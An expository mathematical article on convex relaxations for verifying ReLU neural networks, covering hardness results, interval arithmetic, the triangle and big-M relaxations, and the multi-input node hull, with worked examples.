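# Convex relaxation of ReLU networks: bounds on the optimum, and relaxing node by node or layer by layer

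## The optimisation problem and what a relaxation proves

Convex relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimisation for problems that are too hard to solve exactly. It replaces the set of allowed points with a larger, convex set over which the best value is easy to compute, and that value is a guaranteed bound on the true one. For neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the technique bounds what a trained network can output over a whole region of inputs. Its main use is verification, such as proving that no small change to a particular image alters the label a classifier gives it. Testing individual images cannot prove this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. In verification the weights are fixed, whereas *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (Kim and Pilanci, 2024) uses "convex relaxation" to mean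 a convex replacement for the problem of training the weights.

### The network and the question

A feedforward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers of nodes. Each node takes the vector $x$ of outputs from the previous layer, computes an affine function $z = w \cdot x + b$ with its weights $w$ and bias $b$, called its pre-activation, and outputs $y = \max(0, z)$. The last layer has no ReLU, so its nodes output $z$ directly. We write $f(x)$ for the vector of outputs that the network computes from an input $x$.

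The inputs of interest form a set $X$, usually a box around a data point $x^0$: all inputs in which no coordinate differs from that of $x^0$ by more than some $\epsilon$. The task is to find

$$\min_{x \in X} \; c \cdot f(x) + c_0$$

for a given vector $c$ and number $c_0$. Finding a maximum is the same task with the signs reversed.

Robustness questions fit this form. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If $t$ is the right class and $j$ a wrong one, the margin is $f_t(x) - f_j(x)$, which is linear in the outputs. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) fold the last layer into the objective, so their $c$ is the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. If the smallest margin over the box is positive for every wrong class, no input in the box changes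 the label. With ten classes, checking this takes nine minimisations. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) state the general problem as the implication that if the input lies in $X$, the output lies in some set $Y$. For a network that steers a physical system, $Y$ might be the commands that respect a safety limit. When linear inequalities describe $Y$, each inequality gives one such minimisation or maximisation.

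### Why exact answers are hard

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Minimising a linear function over a convex set described by a list of linear inequalities is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. ReLU constraints can make the set non-convex. The graph of a ReLU, the set of all pairs $(z, \max(0,z))$ over a range of $z$, bends at zero, so it contains $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0, \tfrac12)$.

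If a node's pre-activation $z$ is never negative over the inputs considered, the node computes $y = z$. If $z is never positive, the node outputs zero. In both cases the node is linear over those inputs and is called stable. A node is unstable if $z$ can take both signs, so which case applies depends on the input. Choosing one case for every unstable node makes the whole network affine on the inputs that fit those choices, and a linear program finds the optimum over them. With $k$ unstable nodes, there are up to $2^k$ such programs.

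Could a cleverer method avoid the enumeration? In the worst case almost certainly not, and a construction that Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, sets out in a remark shows why in a few lines. Take some points, with edges joining certain pairs of them, and ask how to split the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This is the MaxCut problem, which is NP-hard. Give each point $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and each edge two nodes:

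$$\max(0, x_i - x_j) + \max(0, x_j - x_i) = |x_i - x_j|.$$

The network outputs the sum over all edges. With the other inputs held fixed, this sum is a convex function of any single input, so we can move that input to 0 or to 1 without lowering the sum. Some choice of zeros and ones for the inputs therefore maximises the sum, and for any such choice the sum counts the edges between the points at 0 and the points at 1. The largest output of this network, which has one hidden layer, is therefore the answer to MaxCut.

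The decision version is to determine whether some input in the set produces an output that meets given linear conditions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that a solution can be checked quickly, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a suitable input of manageable length always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive and solve the resulting linear program. Their version also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

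The problem remains hard under several other restrictions on the network. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the "for every input" form of the question is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hard) for two layers and a single output, on any input set that contains an open set. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, showed that four nodes per layer are enough for NP-completeness, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) has a coNP-completeness result for networks of that width with a single input, which lies between 0 and 1.

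Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation gives a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum for every network.

These theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Soltanalian proves that exact verification remains hard in general even with small random noise on the weights, but adds that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their algorithm, Reluplex, could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. Even on a network this small, however, Reluplex can take several hours to find the smallest label-changing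 perturbation of one example, according to Salman and colleagues.

### Enlarging the feasible set

Let $v$ be the vector containing the input and every node's pre-activation and output, and let $S$ be the set of all such vectors that inputs in $X$ produce. The objective is a linear function of $v$. A relaxation keeps the objective and replaces $S$ with a larger set $R$ that contains it. The minimum over $R$ is therefore at most the minimum over $S$, and the maximum over $R$ is at least the maximum over $S$.

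The set $R$ is an over-approximation, so it may contain spurious points, which no input to the real network produces. The relaxed optimum may occur at one of them, and its difference from the true optimum is called the relaxation gap. If the relaxed minimum of a margin is positive, the true minimum is also positive, which completes the proof. A negative relaxed minimum is inconclusive because the point that attains it may be spurious.

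To obtain a convex $R$, Salman and colleagues replace each equation $y = g(z)$, where $g$ is the activation function, with two inequalities that require $y$ to be at least a convex underestimator of $g$ and at most a concave overestimator. A convex underestimator is a convex function (one whose graph never rises above the chord between two of its points) that is nowhere above $g$ on the range considered. A concave overestimator is a concave function (one whose graph never falls below such a chord) that is nowhere below $g$ on that range. The points between the two form a convex set that contains the graph of $g$. For an unstable ReLU, the tightest such pair encloses a triangle.

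Bounds from the other side are cheap. Any concrete input $x$ in the box has a margin at least as large as the smallest one, so

$$\text{relaxed minimum} \;\le\; \text{true minimum} \;\le\; \text{margin at } x.$$

An attack is a search for an input that makes the right-hand side small. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that lowers the margin and projects it back into the box whenever it leaves. If an attack reaches a negative margin, it has found a counterexample and the network is not robust there. If it reaches 0.3 while the relaxed minimum is −0.4, the true minimum lies between the two, and we still don't know whether the network is robust. The relaxation gap is at most the difference between these two numbers, a bound that is useful for networks too large to solve exactly.

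### The convex-hull principle

Requiring a relaxation to be convex does not in itself weaken the bound when the objective is linear. The convex hull of a set $S$, written $\operatorname{conv} S$, is the smallest convex set that contains $S$, and it consists of all weighted averages of points of $S$. If $S$ is compact (closed and bounded), so that minima exist, then a linear function $\ell$ has the same minimum over $S$ as over $\operatorname{conv} S$.

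The hull contains $S$, so its minimum cannot be higher. For the other direction, take any point $p$ of the hull and write it as $p = \sum_i \lambda_i s_i$, with points $s_i$ in $S$ and nonnegative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Linearity gives

$$\ell(p) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \ell(s_i) \;\ge\; \min_i \ell(s_i) \;\ge\; \min_{s \in S} \ell(s).$$

So no point of the hull does better than the best point of $S$. The same argument works for maxima, and adding a constant to $\ell$ changes nothing. The argument does need linearity. For example, the function $(x - \tfrac12)^2$ has minimum $\tfrac14$ over the set $\{0, 1\}$, but its minimum over the hull, the interval from 0 to 1, is 0.

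This applies to a whole network, whose graph, the set of all pairs $(x, f(x))$ with $x$ in the box, is compact because $f$ is continuous. Minimising a margin over the convex hull of that graph would give the exact answer. The hull is a polytope, since the network is affine on each of finitely many regions, but it is hard to compute. A general polynomial-time method for writing down its inequalities would turn every verification question into a linear program, and would also solve MaxCut. Froese and colleagues report that a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ nodes per hidden layer can have on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ affine regions. They also show that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible exact method in the worst case, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve logical satisfiability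 problems. Practical relaxations therefore take hulls of smaller pieces, or use something looser still.

### Interval arithmetic, soundness and completeness

The simplest relaxation keeps one interval per quantity. Suppose each input $x_k$ of a node lies between $l_k$ and $u_k$. Its pre-activation $z = \sum_k w_k x_k + b$ then lies between

$$L = b + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k l_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k u_k \quad\text{and}\quad U = b + \sum_{w_k > 0} w_k u_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} w_k l_k .$$

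$L$ uses the lower end of an input's interval if its weight is positive and the upper end if it is negative; $U$ uses the opposite ends. Since the ReLU never decreases, the node's output lies between $\max(0, L)$ and $\max(0, U)$. These intervals are the inputs to the next layer, so one pass through the network bounds every output. A node with $L \ge 0$ or $U \le 0$ is stable. A verifier treats a node with $L < 0 < U$ as unstable, but the node may in fact be stable, because beyond the first layer the intervals can be wider than the true ranges.

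A small network from *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) shows the arithmetic at work. It has four inputs between −1 and 1 and four nodes with pre-activations

$$z_1 = \tfrac12 x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = -\tfrac12 x_1 + x_3, \quad z_3 = x_4, \quad z_4 = x_2 + 2,$$

and its output is $y_1 + 2y_2 - y_3 + y_4$. The formula puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ between −1.5 and 1.5, $z_3$ between −1 and 1, and $z_4$ between 1 and 3. Three nodes are unstable; the fourth is stable, with $y_4 = x_2 + 2$. For the output, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $1.5 + 3 - 0 + 3 = 7.5$.

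The true maximum is lower, at 6.5. Raising $x_2$ or $x_3$ never lowers the output, so both can be 1, and any $x_4 \le 0$ removes $y_3$. That leaves $6 - \tfrac12 x_1$, which is largest at $x_1 = -1$. The relaxation gap of 1 arises because the bound uses $y_1 = 1.5$ and $y_2 = 1.5$ together. This pair is spurious, since the first value requires $x_1 = 1$ and the second requires $x_1 = -1$. The lower bound is $0 + 0 - 1 + 1 = 0$, and the input $(0, -1, -1, 1)$ attains it, so the relaxation is exact for the minimum even though it is loose for the maximum.

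Liu and colleagues define soundness and completeness by what a verifier reports. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete verifier also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation where there is none. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. On the small network, its upper bound of 7.5 proves that the output never exceeds 8, but it cannot prove that the output never exceeds 7, although this is true. An attack cannot settle the question either, because there is no counterexample to find. Verifiers that settle such questions combine a relaxation with a search that splits unstable nodes into their two cases, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

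## The convex hull of a single ReLU

Interval arithmetic bounds a ReLU's pre-activation and output separately, so it admits pairs that no ReLU produces, such as a large positive pre-activation with an output of zero. The convex hull of the ReLU's graph constrains the two values jointly. Computing such a hull for a whole network is impractical, but three linear inequalities describe it for a single ReLU.

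Let $y = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ lies in an interval $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, so the node is unstable. The graph consists of two line segments, one from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and the other from $(0, 0)$ to $(u, u)$.

### Deriving the triangle

Two of the inequalities come straight from the definition, since $\max(0,z)$ is at least 0 and at least $z$. The third is an upper limit. A ReLU is a convex function, so its graph never rises above the chord between its two endpoints, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The chord climbs by $u$ over a distance of $u - l$, which gives

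$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) used these constraints to approximate each ReLU in a linear program. The constraints describe a triangle with corners $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, so the approximation is called the triangle relaxation. Some papers call it the Planet relaxation, after Ehlers's verifier.

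To see that the triangle is the convex hull and not merely a set that contains it, write a point $(z, y)$ as a combination of the three corners:

$$(z, y) = \lambda_1 (l, 0) + \lambda_2 (0, 0) + \lambda_3 (u, u), \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1.$$

Solving for the weights gives

$$\lambda_3 = \frac{y}{u}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{y - z}{-l}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{u-l}{-lu}\left(\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} - y\right).$$

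The denominators and the factor in front of the bracket are all positive, so $\lambda_3 \ge 0$ is equivalent to $y \ge 0$, $\lambda_1 \ge 0$ to $y \ge z$, and $\lambda_2 \ge 0$ to the upper limit. A point therefore satisfies the three inequalities exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners. The corners lie on the graph, so every convex set that contains the graph contains the triangle. The triangle is convex and contains the graph, so it is the hull. The three inequalities imply $l \le z \le u$, so we don't need to state those limits separately.

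### The same set, described by functions

The hull is also the region between the ReLU's convex and concave envelopes on $[l,u]$. On this interval, the convex envelope is the greatest convex function that is nowhere above the ReLU, and the concave envelope is the least concave function that is nowhere below it.

Salman and colleagues prove this for any bounded activation function on an interval, except that the hull may lack some boundary points if the function jumps. Their proof uses the fact that a closed convex set is the intersection of all the half-planes that contain it. The half-planes above a non-vertical line together give the convex envelope, those below such a line give the concave envelope, and those with a vertical edge confine $z$ to its interval.

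The ReLU is convex, so it is its own convex envelope. A concave function above it must be at least 0 at $z = l$ and at least $u$ at $z = u$, so it must lie on or above the chord from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The chord is linear and therefore concave, so it is the concave envelope. The hull needs only linear inequalities, so a network relaxed in this way remains a linear program. By contrast, the hull of an activation such as the hyperbolic tangent has a boundary made partly of straight segments and partly of the curve itself.

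### How large the triangle is

The height of the chord above the ReLU is $u(z-l)/(u-l)$ for negative $z$, where it grows with $z$, and $-l(u-z)/(u-l)$ for positive $z$, where it shrinks. The greatest vertical error therefore occurs at $z = 0$ and equals

$$E = \frac{-ul}{u-l}.$$

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) proved in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* that no other straight line above the ReLU has a smaller maximum error. The height of a line at 0 is a weighted average of its heights at $l$ and $u$, with weights $u/(u-l)$ and $-l/(u-l)$. A line above the ReLU has height at least 0 at $l$ and at least $u$ at $u$, so its height at 0, where the ReLU is 0, is at least $E$.

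The triangle has a base of length $|l|$ along the horizontal axis and its third corner at height $u$, so its area is $|l|u/2$.

The error and the area both depend on the bounds. The error satisfies $1/E = 1/|l| + 1/u$, so it is smaller than both $|l|$ and $u$ and grows whenever either bound moves outwards. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the bounds are exact, the error and the area are both 0.5. If a crude calculation gives −3 and 3 instead, the error triples to 1.5 and the area rises ninefold to 4.5. A worse case is a stable node whose true range is 0.5 to 2. Its graph is a single segment and needs no relaxation, but with computed bounds of −1 and 3, its relaxation is a triangle with an error of 0.75.

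The triangle is the exact convex hull of the ReLU graph only over the interval $[l, u]$ used to build it. If the bounds are wider than necessary, the hull covers pre-activations the network never reaches. Without bounds, $y$ has no upper limit, because the third inequality tends to $y \le z - l$ as $u \to \infty$, and this constraint disappears as $l \to -\infty$. Ehlers notes that limits on the network's inputs are usually known, for example because pixel values run from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic then gives some $l$ and $u$ for every node.

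### The big-M encoding

Exact verifiers often describe a ReLU in a different way, with a variable that records which of its two cases applies. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode an unstable ReLU as

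$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the third constraint becomes $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the fourth becomes $y \le z$, so $y = z$, and the first requires $z \ge 0$. The two settings of $a$ therefore produce exactly the two segments of the graph. The name big-M refers to the constants $u$ and $-l$, which only need to be large enough to make the third constraint redundant when $a = 1$ and the fourth redundant when $a = 0$.

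The bounds must be wide enough to contain every value the pre-activation can take. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has a theorem that the encoding is equivalent to $y = \max(0,z)$, assuming $l$ and $u$ are valid bounds. If $u = 3$ for a node whose pre-activation can reach 4, neither value of $a$ permits $z = 4$. The encoding then excludes real behaviour of the network, and a verifier that uses it could certify something false. Bounds that are too wide don't cause this problem while $a$ stays binary.

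Their cost appears once we relax $a$ and let it take any value between 0 and 1. For given $z$, the largest permitted $y$ is then

$$\max_{0 \le a \le 1} \; \min\big(u\,a,\; z - l(1-a)\big).$$

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) eliminates $a$ with a short argument. The first expression increases with $a$ and the second decreases, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal. Setting $ua = z - l + la$ gives

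$$a = \frac{z-l}{u-l}, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

This $a$ lies between 0 and 1 for every $z$ in $[l,u]$, so the value is attainable. Together with $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge z$, this gives the triangle again. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) points out that solvers that work on the relaxed big-M constraints converge to the same bounds as solvers that work on the triangle.

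*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) observes that a relaxed ReLU can have a spurious positive output even when its pre-activation is negative. For example, with $l = -1$, $u = 3$ and $z = -0.5$, setting the relaxed variable $a$ to $1/8$ permits any $y$ up to 0.375, although the real output is 0.

Some earlier verifiers used a single constant $M = \max(-l, u)$ in place of both bounds. The binary encoding is still exact, but its relaxation has the upper limit $y \le (z + M)/2$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, this limit is 1.5 at $z = 0$, twice the height of the triangle there. Tjeng and colleagues compared the two choices on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image with separate bounds and about 4,600 seconds with the single constant. In the slower case, it spent nearly all of that time computing bounds, and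 3% of the images hit the time limit.

They also tried computing $l$ and $u$ over all valid images instead of only the small box around the image in question. The average time to solve the final problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the number of cases the search visited per image rose from two to about 650. Both experiments measure an exact solver, which uses relaxations only to prune its search, so it became slower. A verifier that stops at the relaxation would have produced looser bounds instead.

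### Cheaper shapes

Many verifiers use a larger set than the triangle because it makes the calculation for a whole network faster.

The simplest relaxation is the box $l \le z \le u$, $0 \le y \le u$, which is the set that interval arithmetic gives. Its area is $u(u-l)$ and its largest vertical error is $u$.

The parallel band keeps the triangle's upper edge and replaces the two lower edges with one line of the same slope through the origin:

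$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

Its vertical width is $E$ everywhere, so its area is $E(u-l) = |l|u$, twice that of the triangle. It also extends below zero: at $z = l$ it permits $y = -E$, an output that no ReLU can have. In return it is a zonotope, which Liu and colleagues define as the image of a cube under an affine map. Writing $s = u/(u-l)$, we can express every point of the band as

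$$y = s z + \tfrac{E}{2} + \tfrac{E}{2}\,\alpha, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The ReLU is now an affine function of $z$ plus one new free parameter. Applying the next layer's weights keeps this expression affine, so a verifier can carry it forward without solving a linear program.

A more general shape has the same upper edge and a single lower line of any slope between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; y \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

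where $\alpha$ is now the slope. Every such line lies below the ReLU. If we imposed all of them at once we would recover the triangle, because the largest value of $\alpha z$ over these slopes is $\max(0,z)$. The fast methods keep one line per node.

The parallel band is the case $\alpha = u/(u-l)$. Wang and colleagues call their relaxation based on it the tightest achievable, measuring tightness by the greatest vertical error. A lower line of slope $\alpha$ lies below the ReLU by $\alpha|l|$ at the left end and by $(1-\alpha)u$ at the right end. The larger of these errors is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $\alpha = u/(u-l)$. Other slopes are better by other criteria. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly, two verifiers that choose the lower slope separately from the upper one, give better results than verifiers restricted to the parallel band.

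Even the band gives much tighter bounds than the box. Wang and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with their own method, which builds on the band, on three networks that classify digits. Averaged over 100 images and five perturbation sizes, the output ranges were 112, 230 and 1,271 wide with interval arithmetic, and 52, 102 and 624 wide with their method. Some of the improvement comes from another feature of their method, which keeps each node's bounds as expressions in the network's inputs.

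### An example: the absolute value

Consider the function

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - x$$

for $x$ between −1 and 3. It equals $x$ for positive $x$ and $-x$ for negative $x$, so it is the absolute value $|x|$, and its true range is $[0, 3]$. There is one ReLU, with $z = x$, $l = -1$ and $u = 3$. In terms of its input and output the function is $2y - x$, which is linear.

In interval arithmetic, $2y$ lies between 0 and 6 and $-x$ between −3 and 1, so $2y - x$ lies between −3 and 7. The lower end would need $x = 3$ with $y = 0$, and the upper end $x = -1$ with $y = 3$. In the parallel band, $y$ lies between $\tfrac34 x$ and $\tfrac34(x+1)$, so $2y - x$ lies between $\tfrac12 x$ and $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac32$, which gives $[-0.5, 3]$ over the whole interval. On the triangle, $2y - x$ takes its extreme values at corners. It is 1 at $(-1, 0)$, 0 at $(0,0)$ and 3 at $(3,3)$, so the triangle gives $[0,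 3]$, which is the true range.

| Shape | Limits on $y$ for $-1 \le x \le 3$ | Area | Bounds on $\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | $\max(0,x)$ to $\tfrac34(x+1)$ | 1.5 | $[0, 3]$ |
| Single lower line, slope 1 | $x$ to $\tfrac34(x+1)$ | 2 | $[-1, 3]$ |
| Parallel band, slope ¾ | $\tfrac34 x$ to $\tfrac34(x+1)$ | 3 | $[-0.5, 3]$ |
| Single lower line, slope ½ | $\tfrac12 x$ to $\tfrac34(x+1)$ | 4 | $[0, 3]$ |
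| Single lower line, slope 0 | $0$ to $\tfrac34(x+1)$ | 6 | $[-3, 3]$ |
| Box | $0$ to $3$ | 12 | $[-3, 7]$ |

Area is a poor guide to the bound. The line of slope ½ encloses twice the area of the line of slope 1, yet it gives the exact answer and the line of slope 1 does not. Slope ½ is exact for this function because it makes $2y - x$ at least $x - x = 0$. For the function $y$ alone, it gives a minimum of −0.5, when the true minimum is 0. Slope 0 gives the exact minimum for $y$, although it gave the worst bound of all the single lines on $|x|$.

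The triangle needs no such matching. Because it is the convex hull of the graph, it gives the true minimum and maximum of every linear function $pz + qy$. These are the smallest and largest of the values at the three corners, $pl$, $0$ and $(p+q)u$. The triangle is exact in this sense. It still contains points that are not on the graph, such as $(1, 1.5)$, but they cannot change the minimum or maximum.

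The guarantee covers only linear functions of $z$ and $y$. In a network, $z$ is usually a weighted sum of several inputs, and the objective may depend on those inputs separately. Tjeng and colleagues note that the relaxed encoding then no longer gives the convex hull, and that the bounds on the individual inputs provide further constraints.

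## One node over all its inputs

The triangle relaxation constrains a node's output $y$ only through its pre-activation $z = w \cdot x + b$, so any two inputs with the same $z$ have the same upper limit on $y$. For example, a node with $z = x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs between 0 and 1 has pre-activation 0 at both the centre of the square, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the corner $(1,1)$, and the triangle permits $y = \tfrac12$ at both. Every convex relaxation must permit this value at the centre, because the centre is the midpoint of $(1,0)$, where the node outputs 1, and $(0,1)$, where it outputs 0. But the corner is not an average of other points of the square, so a convex relaxation can restrict $y$ to 0 there.

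The set that makes full use of this is the vector-input node hull. For a node whose inputs satisfy $L_i \le x_i \le U_i$, it is

$$\operatorname{conv}\{(x, y) : L \le x \le U,\; y = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)\}.$$

In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) derived this relaxation to speed up exact solvers. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) described it by inequalities in $x$ and $y$ alone and built incomplete verifiers on it. The relaxation gives exact bounds for every linear function of $y$ and the individual inputs, not only for functions of $y$ and $z$.

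### The maximum of two numbers

The larger of two numbers is a ReLU function:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The true maximum of $f$ on the unit square is 1. If $y$ is the output of the one node, then $f = x_2 + y$.

Interval arithmetic puts $x_1 - x_2$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between 0 and 1, so it bounds $f$ by $1 + 1 = 2$. Reaching 2 would require $x_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$ together, but $y = 1$ occurs only at $x_2 = 0$.

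With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper edge of the triangle is $y \le \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. Adding $x_2$ to both sides gives

$$f \le \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2 + 1) \le 1.5.$$

The relaxation attains 1.5 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ with $y = \tfrac12$. This point is spurious because the real node outputs 0 there. Writing the maximum as a different network would not fix this, because by a known theorem, triangle-type relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum.

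The hull has two upper limits in place of the triangle's one:

$$y \le x_1, \qquad y \le 1 - x_2.$$

The node outputs either 0 or $x_1 - x_2$. Neither value exceeds $x_1$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nonnegative, and neither exceeds $1 - x_2$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are at most 1. Adding $x_2$ to both sides of $y \le 1 - x_2$ gives $f = x_2 + y \le 1$, and 1 is the true maximum of $f$.

The triangle relaxation's upper bound is the average of $y \le x_1$ and $y \le 1 - x_2$, so it follows from them and we can drop it. No further inequalities are needed. The graph of the node consists of two flat triangles that meet along the diagonal of the square. In coordinates $(x_1, x_2, y)$, its convex hull is the tetrahedron with corners $(0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$, whose four faces lie on $y = 0$, $y = x_1 - x_2$, $y = x_1$ and $y = 1 - x_2$. The tetrahedron's volume is 1/6, half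 that of the set the triangle relaxation permits over the same square.

### The general inequalities

For a node with $n$ inputs, a change of scale makes the pattern visible. One end of each input's interval makes $w_i x_i$ as small as possible and the other makes it as large as possible. Let $t_i$ measure how far $x_i$ has moved from the first end to the second, from 0 to 1, and let $c_i = |w_i|(U_i - L_i)$ be the amount by which this raises the pre-activation. We can leave out inputs with zero weight. Then

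$$z = l + \sum_i c_i t_i, \qquad u = l + \sum_i c_i,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the interval-arithmetic bounds, which are exact for one node over a box. Suppose that $l < 0 < u$.

Now treat $u$ as a budget and divide it among the inputs, giving input $i$ a share $r_i$ between 0 and $c_i$. Every such division yields a valid upper limit:

$$y \le \sum_i r_i t_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i \le c_i, \quad \sum_i r_i = u.$$

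To prove it, we need the right-hand side to be at least 0 and at least $z$. The first is clear, since no term is negative. For the second, subtract $z$ and use $t_i \le 1$:

$$\sum_i r_i t_i - z = -l - \sum_i (c_i - r_i) t_i \;\ge\; -l - \sum_i (c_i - r_i) = -l - (u - l) + u = 0.$$

Dividing the budget in proportion to the $c_i$ gives $u(z - l)/(u - l)$, which is the triangle's upper edge. The triangle uses this one division everywhere in the box, while the hull uses all of them. For the maximum of two numbers, we have $t_1 = x_1$ and $t_2 = 1 - x_2$, both $c_i$ are 1, and the budget is 1. Assigning the whole budget to one input or the other gives the two limits $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$.

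At a given input, the lowest limit comes from spending first where $t_i$ is smallest. Some set $I$ of inputs then receives its full $c_i$, one further input $h$ receives whatever is left, and the rest receive nothing. Only divisions of this form matter, which gives the family that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive:

$$y \le \sum_{i \in I} c_i t_i + \Big(u - \sum_{i \in I} c_i\Big) t_h,$$

for every set $I$ that the budget covers and every $h$ that would take it over budget. They prove that these inequalities, together with $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and the limits of the box, describe the hull exactly.

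The list can be very long. Each pair $(I, h)$ corresponds to an edge of the box along which the pre-activation changes sign, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that the number of pairs lies between $n$ and $\lceil n/2 \rceil \binom{n}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$. A node with 20 inputs between 0 and 1, all with weight 1, and a bias of −9.5 has a budget of 10.5, so in each inequality ten inputs get a full share and an eleventh gets a half share. There are 1,847,560 ways to choose them, and every resulting inequality is necessary. With 100 inputs, there can be up to about $5 \times 10^{30}$ inequalities.

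### Why no tighter inequality exists

The budget argument proves that the inequalities are valid, but not that they are the tightest. The rest of the proof uses submodularity, a property of functions that assign a number to each subset of a collection.

Every point of the box can be written as a weighted average of corners, usually in many ways. Because the ReLU is convex, the largest $y$ in the hull at a given $x$ is the highest average output over all these ways. Anderson and colleagues use the example of a node with $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ on the unit square. At the point $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, averaging the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives an output of 0, since the node is inactive at both, while averaging $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives 0.25. Putting the high inputs in the same corner gives the higher average because raising one input adds at least as much to the output when the others are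 already high.

As a function of the set of inputs at their high ends, the output therefore has increasing returns. Its negative is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. For such functions, a standard theorem identifies the best average. It uses a chain of corners that starts with all inputs low and raises them one at a time, in order of decreasing $t_i$. The first inputs raised add nothing to the output, because the pre-activation is still negative. The input that takes the pre-activation past zero adds part of its $c_i$, and every later one adds all of it. These shares match those in the budget rule, so the average output along the chain equals the upper limit. Because real points of the graph average to that limit, no valid inequality can cut it off.

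### Finding a violated inequality

A solver can check a point $(x, y)$ without going through the whole list of inequalities. It computes the $t_i$, sorts them, allocates the budget from the smallest upwards and compares the result with $y$. If $y$ is larger, the inequality just computed is the one that the point violates most. Sorting takes time proportional to $n \log n$. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to $n$ by solving a weighted median problem, which finds the cut-off value of $t_i$ without sorting all the inputs. The ellipsoid algorithm for linear programs needs only such a test, and a classical result on it implies that the relaxation with this hull at every node can be solved in polynomial time.

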